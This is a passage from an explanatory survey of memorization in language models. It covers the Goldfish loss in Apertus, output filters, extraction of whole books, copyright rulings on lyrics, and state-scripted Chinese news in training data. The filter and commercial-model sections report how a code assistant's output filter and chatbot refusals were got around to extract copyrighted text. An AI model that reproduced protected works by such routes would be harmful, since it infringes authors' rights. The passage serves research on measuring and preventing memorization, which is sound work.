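*Gᵢ* is 1 if token *i* counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it generates the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and a wrong guess usually makes the following text diverge from the original.

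A model that gives every token in a 256-token passage a probability of 0.999 will generate the whole passage 77% of the time. In an example from Hans and colleagues, training omits a third of the tokens, and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.95. The chance of generating the whole passage then falls to about 1%.

Apertus omits only one token in 50, or about five in this passage. If the model gave each of those five a probability of 0.95, it would still generate the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.5, it would do so about 2% of the time. Omitting so few tokens therefore makes reproduction unlikely only if those tokens are hard to guess.

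### Omitting the same tokens from every copy

If training omitted tokens at random, the model would usually learn from a second copy the tokens omitted from the first. Apertus omits 2% of tokens, so the chance of a given token being omitted from both copies would be 0.02², or 1 in 2,500. Omitting every fiftieth token would not solve this, because a passage can start at a different point in each training sequence.

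Hans and colleagues instead use the preceding tokens to determine whether to omit the next one. A hash function converts the last *h* tokens into a number between 0 and 1, which is effectively arbitrary but always the same for the same tokens. Training omits the next token if the number is below 1/*k*. The table uses invented hash values and treats each word as a token, with *h* = 3 and *k* = 4.

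| Preceding three words | Next word | Hash value | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor opened | the | 0.62 | yes |
| mayor opened the | new | 0.11 | no |
| opened the new | bridge | 0.81 | yes |
| the new bridge | on | 0.47 | yes |
| new bridge on | Monday | 0.90 | yes |

If this sentence appears again on another page, training omits "new" again because the three words before it are still "mayor opened the". If training omitted words at random, it might omit "new" from the first copy and "bridge" from the second, and the model would learn every word from the two copies together.

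When Hans and colleagues compared the methods at the same rate, random omission led to only slightly more memorization than the others. The case for hashing therefore depends more on this reasoning than on measured results.

If the context length, *h*, is short, the model may never learn some common phrases. With seven tokens, for example, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power". A longer context avoids this but makes the choice of tokens more sensitive to small differences between copies. Hans and colleagues used 13 tokens. Apertus used 50, so a quotation shorter than 50 tokens gets no consistent protection, because the hash at every token also depends on the text before the quotation on each page.

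### Tests on repeated text

Hans and colleagues first tried to force memorization by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model completed 84 of the articles word for word after standard training, but none when training omitted a quarter of the tokens. They then trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia articles, each repeated 50 times. With a quarter or a third of the tokens omitted, the models' continuations resembled the articles about as closely as continuations from a model that had never seen the articles.

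To test their much lower rate, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, once with the standard loss and once with the Goldfish loss. The training text included Project Gutenberg passages repeated up to 128 times. The Goldfish loss kept recall low at every size, although recall of the most repeated passages rose slightly in the largest model.

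They also planted Gutenberg passages in the training data for Apertus itself. To test recall, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model 500 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original text. The overlap score is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. The table also shows the longest unbroken match as a share of the original, and the share of distinct tokens in the model's output.

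| Copies | Overlap, greedy decoding | Overlap, random sampling | Longest unbroken match, greedy | Distinct tokens, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.011 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.010 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0.221 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0.230 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.010 | 0.235 |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.246 |
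| 64 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.011 | 0.270 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.013 | 0.313 |

Even with 128 copies, the overlap was only 0.01 higher than for passages the model had never seen. The longest unbroken match averaged six or seven tokens.

Under greedy decoding, the model often fell into repetitive loops, which can lower the overlap score even when it has memorized the text. Only 22% to 31% of its tokens were distinct, compared with 54% in the originals. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which raised the share of distinct tokens to about 50% and left the overlap just as low. But sampling is a weaker test of memorization, since one unlikely token can lead the model away from a text it has memorized. The rise in distinct tokens under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 31.3%, suggests that the copies did have some effect on the model.

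These results are limited evidence for the Goldfish loss because the developers had no 70-billion-parameter model trained without it for comparison. In 15 trillion tokens, 128 copies amount to one copy per 117 billion tokens, close to the rate at which the Hubble models memorized very little even with ordinary training. The planted passages also stopped appearing after 12 trillion tokens, so the model had time to forget them. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage, so dilution and early placement may not explain the whole result. The smaller models are better evidence of the Goldfish loss's effect because they were trained on the same text with and without it.

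### The texts Apertus still recalled

Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 had an overlap of at least 0.7. This count leaves out tables, recipe lists and contents pages, which a model can often continue by following the pattern. All 22 came from famous works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The rest of the training data contained these works many times, in slightly different versions.

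Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute the failures to those near-duplicates. Suppose another page says "The mayor formally opened the new bridge on Monday". The three words before "new" are now "formally opened the", which have a different hash value, perhaps 0.58. Training on this copy therefore includes "new", which was left out when training on the original sentence.

With a 50-token context, one changed token can alter the choice at each of the next 50 positions. The planted passages had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so most contexts contained at least two line breaks. A web version with the same words but different line breaks would have a different hash value almost everywhere, and the model would learn nearly every token from the two versions together. Differences in how the software split words into tokens, such as after a space at the start of a line, had the same effect.

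This explanation fits all 22 cases, and Hans and colleagues had warned of the weakness. But famous works also have many exact copies, and pages that quote or discuss them could make the omitted words easier to guess. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed to train a model without the near-duplicates, or with a hash that ignored line breaks.

Hans and colleagues recommended standardizing text before hashing it, so that unusual dashes or spaces would not affect the result. Apertus's published algorithm does not include this step. Standardizing would probably have prevented the problem with line breaks, but would not help when a word changes.

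The position of the prompt also matters, as it did in the fill-in-the-middle experiments. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which supplied the method for planting the passages, found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from further into a text. Among the 5% of passages with the highest recall in Apertus, average recall varied little with the starting point, but different passages scored highest at different points. A test from a single starting point could therefore miss some of these passages.

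### Costs and remaining leaks

At Apertus's rate, about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens did not count towards the loss. The model still had to process them, so making up for them would take about 2% more training. The extra training needed rises with the share of tokens omitted from the loss. With a quarter omitted, Hans and colleagues needed 26.7 billion tokens to match the progress of standard training on 20 billion.

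Hernández-Cano and colleagues found no consistent loss of ability in their smaller models. The table lists the standard model's result first and the Goldfish model's second. Better models have lower perplexity and higher scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model size | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
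|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18.71 / 18.96 | 52.3 / 52.4 | 35.2 / 32.3 |
| 3 billion | 15.42 / 15.01 | 59.9 / 59.9 | 40.4 / 40.1 |
| 8 billion | 13.15 / 12.44 | 65.7 / 66.6 | 46.0 / 46.7 |

The Goldfish loss does much less to hide what a text was about, or that the model trained on it. In Hans and colleagues' experiment with repeated Wikipedia articles, a membership test based on loss had an AUC of 0.996 even when a quarter of the tokens were omitted from the training loss, because the model still learned from the other three-quarters. Continuations from a model trained this way scored 75% for similarity in meaning to the original, compared with 97% after standard training and 5% for a model that had not seen the text. The Apertus developers separately replaced some private details, namely email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, with markers before training.

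A determined user may also recover more of the wording. Hans and colleagues tried a search that kept 30 candidate continuations at once. Training text was still hard to extract from a model trained with a third of its tokens omitted, but the search became more effective as training omitted fewer tokens. Apertus omits far fewer than a third, and its reported tests used only greedy decoding and random sampling.

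### Filters that block matching output

A developer can instead leave training unchanged and block output that matches known text. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues got around the filter by giving variables French names in the prompt. Copilot then produced a well-known function from the video game Quake with the French names. When they put a comment symbol before each line of the prompt, Copilot reproduced the function with the same symbol before every line.

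They also built a stricter filter, MemFree, which checks every token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list, MemFree chooses another. This guarantees that no listed sequence appears, but the model can change one token and then continue with the memorized text. Models did this without any special prompting, by misspelling a word, changing the punctuation or writing "&" for "and".

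The filter needs little storage because it uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored run but occasionally reports a match where there is none. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, storing only the repeated runs took 1.6 gigabytes, while storing every run would have taken 40.5. Ippolito and colleagues found no loss of performance on other tasks, though such a filter can also block harmless stock phrases.

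Filters offer little protection for an open model such as Apertus, because anyone who downloads it can run it without one. Its downloads had passed four million by September 2026, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

### Confining repeated text to removable neurons

Another approach lets a model memorize repeated text in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried training one group of neurons only on repeated documents and the rest only on other text. This made the model worse, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated documents. The model also came to depend on the neurons the researchers planned to remove.

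Their improved method trains 70% of the neurons in certain layers on every document and reserves the other 30% as a pool. Each document has an identifier that activates a fixed part of the pool, so every copy uses the same neurons. Training on other documents disturbs those neurons less often than the shared ones, and memory of the exact text tends to build up there. After training, the developer deletes the pool.

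In a small test with 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, standard training brought the loss on those stories close to zero. With the new method, deleting the pool raised that loss to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. These models predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated data.

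The main drawback is that the developer must train neurons that the finished model will not use, and smaller models lost more general ability when the researchers removed those neurons. The largest test used only 2 billion training tokens, and nobody tried to extract the stories with adversarial prompts.

The method also requires software to recognize the copies. It still worked when a repeated story received the wrong identifier 10% of the time, but was much less effective at 50%. A near-copy that the software misses would get its own identifier. The model could then store what it learned from each version in different neurons and reinforce the shared wording in the part of the model that remains.

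## Books and song lyrics that models can reproduce at length

The 22 planted passages that Apertus still reproduced all came from famous works. Some other models can reproduce much longer stretches of famous books, and in a few cases nearly the whole book. Their developers have not published how many copies of each book the models trained on, so most of the evidence that duplication is responsible comes from comparing popular books with obscure ones.

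### How much of a book a model has memorized

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew half at random and hand-picked the other half, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. An earlier version of the study covered 17 models and 50 books.

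The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of a book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. This method, called probabilistic extraction, takes only one run of the model per passage.

A 50-token continuation counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. To reach that level, the model has to assign an average probability of about 0.87 per token. One quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 35% in a Llama 1 model, so a tester would need about three attempts to obtain it.

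The result for a whole book is its coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted continuation:

coverage(τ) = characters in any continuation with probability ≥ τ / characters in the book

Most books had less than 2% coverage, even in Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized the most. But its coverage was 49% for *The Alchemist* and 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it had memorized essentially all of Orwell's *1984*. These cases are not visible in an average over the whole collection. The researchers could extract only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages from the same model.

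The table shows how the coverage of *Harry Potter* changes with the minimum probability, for three models that all trained on Books3.

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the large difference between them. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. Meta has not released Llama 3.1's training data, so it's unclear whether the newer models saw more copies of these books or something else about their training changed.

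Coverage also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

### Comparing books with text the model has never seen

To check that these probabilities reflected memorization, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only extractable passages were the copyright notice and popular quotations. No other continuation had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, so the threshold of 0.1% was very cautious.

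*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* turns this kind of check into a formal test, called a matched comparison, and gives an example of what can go wrong without one. An earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats finding one as evidence that the model memorized the sentence. The method worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

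To run a matched comparison on a sample of passages, a researcher collects *N* similar passages that the model cannot have seen and scores every passage in the same way. Each passage under test then gets a *p*-value:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 5,000 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage under test, *p* is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A researcher who claims memorization only when *p* is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag unseen text about once in 1,000 tests. This error rate holds only if the comparison passages are unseen and otherwise similar to the ones under test.

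The length of the continuation makes a large difference to how reliably a match indicates memorization. In the Wikipedia comparison with OLMo 2, about 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions could be false positives. When the researchers held false positives to about 0.1%, they found memorization in 2.6% of the 50-token continuations but only 1.1% of the 10-token ones, even though exact matches were far more common at 10 tokens.

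For a single book, the researchers used a simpler comparison. They paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author, and took the highest probability of any continuation in the newer book as the threshold. They first had to remove old text that the newer books quoted. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen.

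The resulting thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The table shows how much of each book exceeded its own threshold, and how much exceeded a threshold 100,000 times as high.

| Book | Above the threshold | Above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

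In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold. Each threshold comes from a single newer book, and another book by the same author might contain a passage with a higher probability. The last column suggests this would not change the results much.

At a threshold of 10⁻²¹, the tokens in a 50-token passage have an average probability of only about 0.38 each. A tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and a tester could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

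### Whole books from a few words

A tester who extracts a book in 50-token pieces must already have at least half of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tried to obtain *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the book's first sentence. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. They fed the model's output back to it as the prompt for the next piece. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter number.

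The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most differences were in spacing, capitalization and other formatting. The model sometimes wrote "Mom" where the book has "Mum", or skipped a one-line paragraph, but then returned to the original text. Training methods such as the Goldfish loss rely on a wrong token leading the model away from a memorized passage, but a few wrong tokens may not be enough when a text is memorized this thoroughly.

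The researchers describe *Harry Potter* as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, had similar success with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They gave Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens and had it generate the rest by greedy decoding, 30 tokens at a time. The output closely resembled the whole book. The model did not reproduce any of the other eight books they tried as completely.

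### Commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and may also filter the output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Two of the 13 were out of copyright. They counted only long stretches of output that were nearly identical to the book's text.

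For *Harry Potter*, researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced almost all of three other books, including *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

Safeguards did not stop two of the models from continuing *Harry Potter* when simply asked to, though the other two at first refused. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than how much it had memorized. The researchers used different settings for each model and did not try to find the most text each could produce. They warn against using the figures to rank the models.

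The researchers informed the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results do not show what current chatbots would reproduce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported further extraction tests, but these also used older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1).

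### Popularity as a substitute for copy counts

Popular books tend to have more copies on the web, so Ma and colleagues used the number of ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, as a rough substitute for the number of copies. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 70B on 32 books from Project Gutenberg. The correlation between a book's number of ratings and how closely the model's continuations matched the original was 0.5. *The Communist Manifesto* had the highest similarity, 0.95, followed by *Alice* at 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* at 0.76.

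Some of this correlation may arise because the least popular books were missing from the model's training data. Project Gutenberg added five of the 32 books after the training cutoff, and four of those had almost no ratings. Ratings can also be a poor guide to how widely a book is copied online. In a smaller test of nine books, the model reproduced five well, including *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, which had only 344 ratings, compared with 546,286 for *The Time Machine*. Religious texts may circulate widely online without attracting many reviews.

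*RECAP* (2025) found only a slight positive relationship between extraction and book sales, and noted that book length is hard to control for. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.70 across 81 books, between Goodreads ratings and the share of a book that their models reproduced.

Their measure of that share is open to serious objections because it counts every match of five or more words. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that such short matches can easily occur by chance or because the prompt gives away the wording. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In the larger of the study's two main experiments, 77% of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words and only 6% was in runs of more than 50 words.

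The study checked how often its books matched unrelated text, but answering Cooper's objection would require a different control, in which the whole procedure is run on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. In GPT-4o's output, matching runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*.

Even a reliable correlation would not show whether copying or fame causes memorization. When Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models on the same numbers of copies of popular and obscure books, the models memorized both about equally well. This suggests that the number of copies matters far more than fame.

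Quotations provide further evidence, because comparing passages from the same book holds the book's fame constant. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, from four companies, had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that the researchers confirmed appear on many websites. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of which quote well-known sources such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

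Quotations cannot account for the memorization of a whole novel. To find out whether web pages could, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two large web corpora for the longest passages they had extracted from each book. About 90% of the passages of more than 150 words had no exact match in either corpus. When the search ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web with different capitalization or punctuation, so a count of exact copies would have missed them.

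Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that the models probably also trained on complete books, since 80 of the 81 were in at least one of two pirated collections. But being in such a collection is not enough for a model to memorize a book. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, is in Books3, and its coverage was below 0.4% in every model they tested. Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter*, which would be hard to explain if that book had also occurred just once in the training data.

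None of these studies counted how many copies of a whole book a model had trained on. The tested models did not train on the two web corpora, whose builders had already removed many duplicates. How a developer handles the copies may also matter. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. The book's popularity alone cannot explain this difference. Alibaba and DeepSeek may not have used the whole book, may have removed more of its copies, or may have trained on it fewer times.

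### Song lyrics and the courts

Lyrics are easier to reproduce in full than books because they are much shorter. If a model samples randomly and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a 300-token lyric without error about 5% of the time, but it will practically never reproduce a whole novel. Repeated choruses also help, since the model can copy them from its own earlier output. Many websites carry the same popular lyrics, and OpenAI has said its models are more likely to repeat text that appears on many sites.

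In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The court held that ChatGPT's output of song lyrics infringed copyright, and that the lyrics memorized in the model were also infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

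The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, against Suno, which makes a music-generating model. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as a form of reproduction. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which loses some detail but still contains the work. Suno must pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026), but the ruling is not yet final.

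A British court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion in November 2025. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, it found that the model did not store its training images and so was not an infringing copy. Two years earlier, researchers had tried to extract 350,000 training images from Stable Diffusion and recovered about a hundred. A model may therefore contain copies of some works but not others.

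American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. In two cases in 2025, judges in California held that training on books could be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted a lack of convincing evidence that the models could output substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books.

Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book matters because copyright law restricts making and distributing copies, even if nobody reads them. If the weights of Llama 3.1 70B contain a copy of *Harry Potter*, everyone who downloads the model makes another one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded the model a million times. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, and could also order the destruction of the model.

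Lemley and Cooper note that copyright law has never had to decide whether something that only might produce a work is a copy of it. They think American courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work in a straightforward way. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

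Under such a test, *Harry Potter* would probably count as a copy in Llama 3.1 70B and *Sandman Slim* would not. *The Da Vinci Code* would be harder to decide, because the model has memorized far more of it than a tester could realistically extract. The outcome would also depend on how much effort extraction could take before a court no longer considered it straightforward.

These differences make it hard for authors to sue as a group, because members of a class action have to show that they suffered a common injury. Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a lead plaintiff in the California case against Meta. Coates was another plaintiff, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost a third of his book *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

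Courts and legislators may also consider how a developer handled duplicates. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that policymakers may be less willing to protect developers who made choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately repeating particular books. To apply such a rule, a court would need to know how many times the model trained on the book, which outside researchers have had to estimate from reviews and sales.

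## State-scripted news in training data and models' political answers

Text that recurs across the web may also affect the opinions a model expresses, even if the model never recites it. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that government-controlled news already has this effect. Five of the paper's six studies concern news that the Chinese state wrote or selected, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

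### How scripted articles spread

Chinese authorities regularly send newspapers an article and require them to print it. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, calls this scripted propaganda. Newspapers edit the articles lightly, so the printed versions are near-duplicates. On 90% of days from 2012 to 2022, the vast majority of Communist Party newspapers carried some scripted material. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that newspapers increasingly reprinted the scripts word for word. Between 2012 and 2019, about 10% of the articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular news portal, were scripted.

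For the *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues used 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call both "state-coordinated media". Removing duplicates and cleaning the text left about 622,000 articles.

Many near-copies probably survived this step. In one sample of 41,517 scripted articles, 6,499 used a script that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, out of at most 46 in the collection. These 6,499 articles formed only 1,788 groups.

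### Matching web pages to the scripts

In study 1, the researchers looked for text from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus compiled from versions of C4 and OSCAR. They compared documents by their five-word shingles, using cosine similarity instead of resemblance. If no shingle occurs twice in the same document, the formula is:

cosine similarity = shared shingles / √(shingles in A × shingles in B)

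A web page counted as a match if its similarity to any state-coordinated article was at least 0.2. Suppose a script has 400 words and a web page has 1,000, so they have 396 and 996 shingles. A similarity of 0.2 then requires 126 shared shingles, which one copied passage of 130 words would supply.

Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either between the two texts or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did. Most matched pages shared only some passages with an article, often because the page combined several unrelated pieces of text.

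The search matched 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

The paper reports that the 1.64% of documents that share text with state-coordinated articles is about 41 times the share with a Chinese Wikipedia address. When the researchers instead searched for Wikipedia's text, as they had for the state-coordinated articles, the ratio fell to about 12.

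| Documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX | Share |
|---|---|
| Share text with state-coordinated articles | 1.64% |
| Share text with Chinese Wikipedia | 0.13% |
| Have a Wikipedia address | 0.04% |
| Have a Chinese government or court address | 1.65% |

The researchers' article for general readers, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026), gives only the larger ratio. It also describes the matches as "state-produced news content", although most contain only passages from it.

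Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten websites with the most matches, which included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, together supplied less than 1% of all matches. Waight and colleagues think that some of the text came directly from newspapers required to print it, but that most of it probably reached the corpus as standard official language that had spread across the Chinese internet. Excluding state news sites would therefore leave most of the matched text in the corpus.

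### Copies that survived deduplication

CulturaX's compilers had already removed duplicates. Waight and colleagues note that this could have made Wikipedia look rarer, because they may have kept another site's copy of a page and dropped the Wikipedia original. Deduplication would also have removed some complete reprints of scripted articles.

Deduplication would have had much less effect on partial copies. In the example above, the script and the web page have a resemblance of only 0.10, far too low for the usual near-duplicate settings to flag them. This may be one reason so many of the matches are partial.

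The 3.1 million matches show how widely official language has spread, but not how often a model would train on any one passage. They amount to about five web pages for each state-coordinated article, but that doesn't mean each article was copied five times. One slogan may appear on a hundred thousand pages, while a complete article may appear on none.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

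Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so study 2 used memorization as indirect evidence of what the data contains. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, then gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase. A completion counted as memorized if changing less than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending.

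The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, about half as many completions counted. *Memorization Evidence* (2026), a page on the study's companion website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases.

A model could produce a ten-word ending without having seen a particular article, and many of the phrases were strings of slogans that appear in many official documents. The researchers therefore checked how predictable the endings were in a 5% sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation there, compared with 44% of the others, so the state-coordinated phrases should have been harder to guess.

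The same check gives rough copy counts. The typical state-coordinated opening occurred 89 times in the sample, or about 1,800 times in the full Chinese corpus. The typical opening from other web text occurred 3,469 times in the sample, or about 69,000 times in the full corpus. Models completed the state-coordinated phrases at least as often as the others, even though the typical state-coordinated opening was about 39 times rarer in CulturaX.

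These counts do not support Waight and colleagues' suggestion that repetition explains the models' success with state-coordinated phrases. The commercial models may have trained on text with very different counts. The published examples of ordinary web phrases are mostly copyright notices and disclaimers, which companies may filter out more thoroughly than CulturaX's compilers did.

The researchers also ran a harder test to find out whether the models had trained on whole articles. They took three consecutive sentences from each of the 6,499 widely printed articles and gave the models the first half of each passage. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of the passages, GPT-3.5 Instruct ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one. The highest rate is only 0.4%, but the researchers just needed to show that some articles were in the training data.

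A few of the passages are weak evidence even of that. For example, Xi's messages of condolence after an aircraft fire in Moscow and an explosion in Beirut use almost the same sentences, so a model trained on similar messages could come close to either one without having it in its training data. Other completions are harder to explain this way, including one by Claude 3 Opus that matched the original exactly.

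### Further training on scripted news

Study 3 tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled media, and on Chinese web pages with no close match to state-coordinated articles. The two sets of news had the same mix of broad topics, publication years and article lengths.

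They then taught every version to answer questions, using the same mostly English examples, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version without the additional Chinese text. If the text had no effect, GPT-4o should have chosen each version about half the time.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, for a total of no more than 3.3 million. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the change therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and some was specific to the scripts.

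The percentage measures how often an answer became more favourable, but not by how much. Sometimes the change was large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, it answered that China was a democracy. The change was smaller when the question was whether local elections are fair. The original model's answer was already mostly positive, and training on scripted news only removed the qualification.

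The effect was weaker when the researchers asked questions in English. It was stronger in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The additional news had less effect when the researchers used Chinese instead of English examples to teach the models to answer questions.

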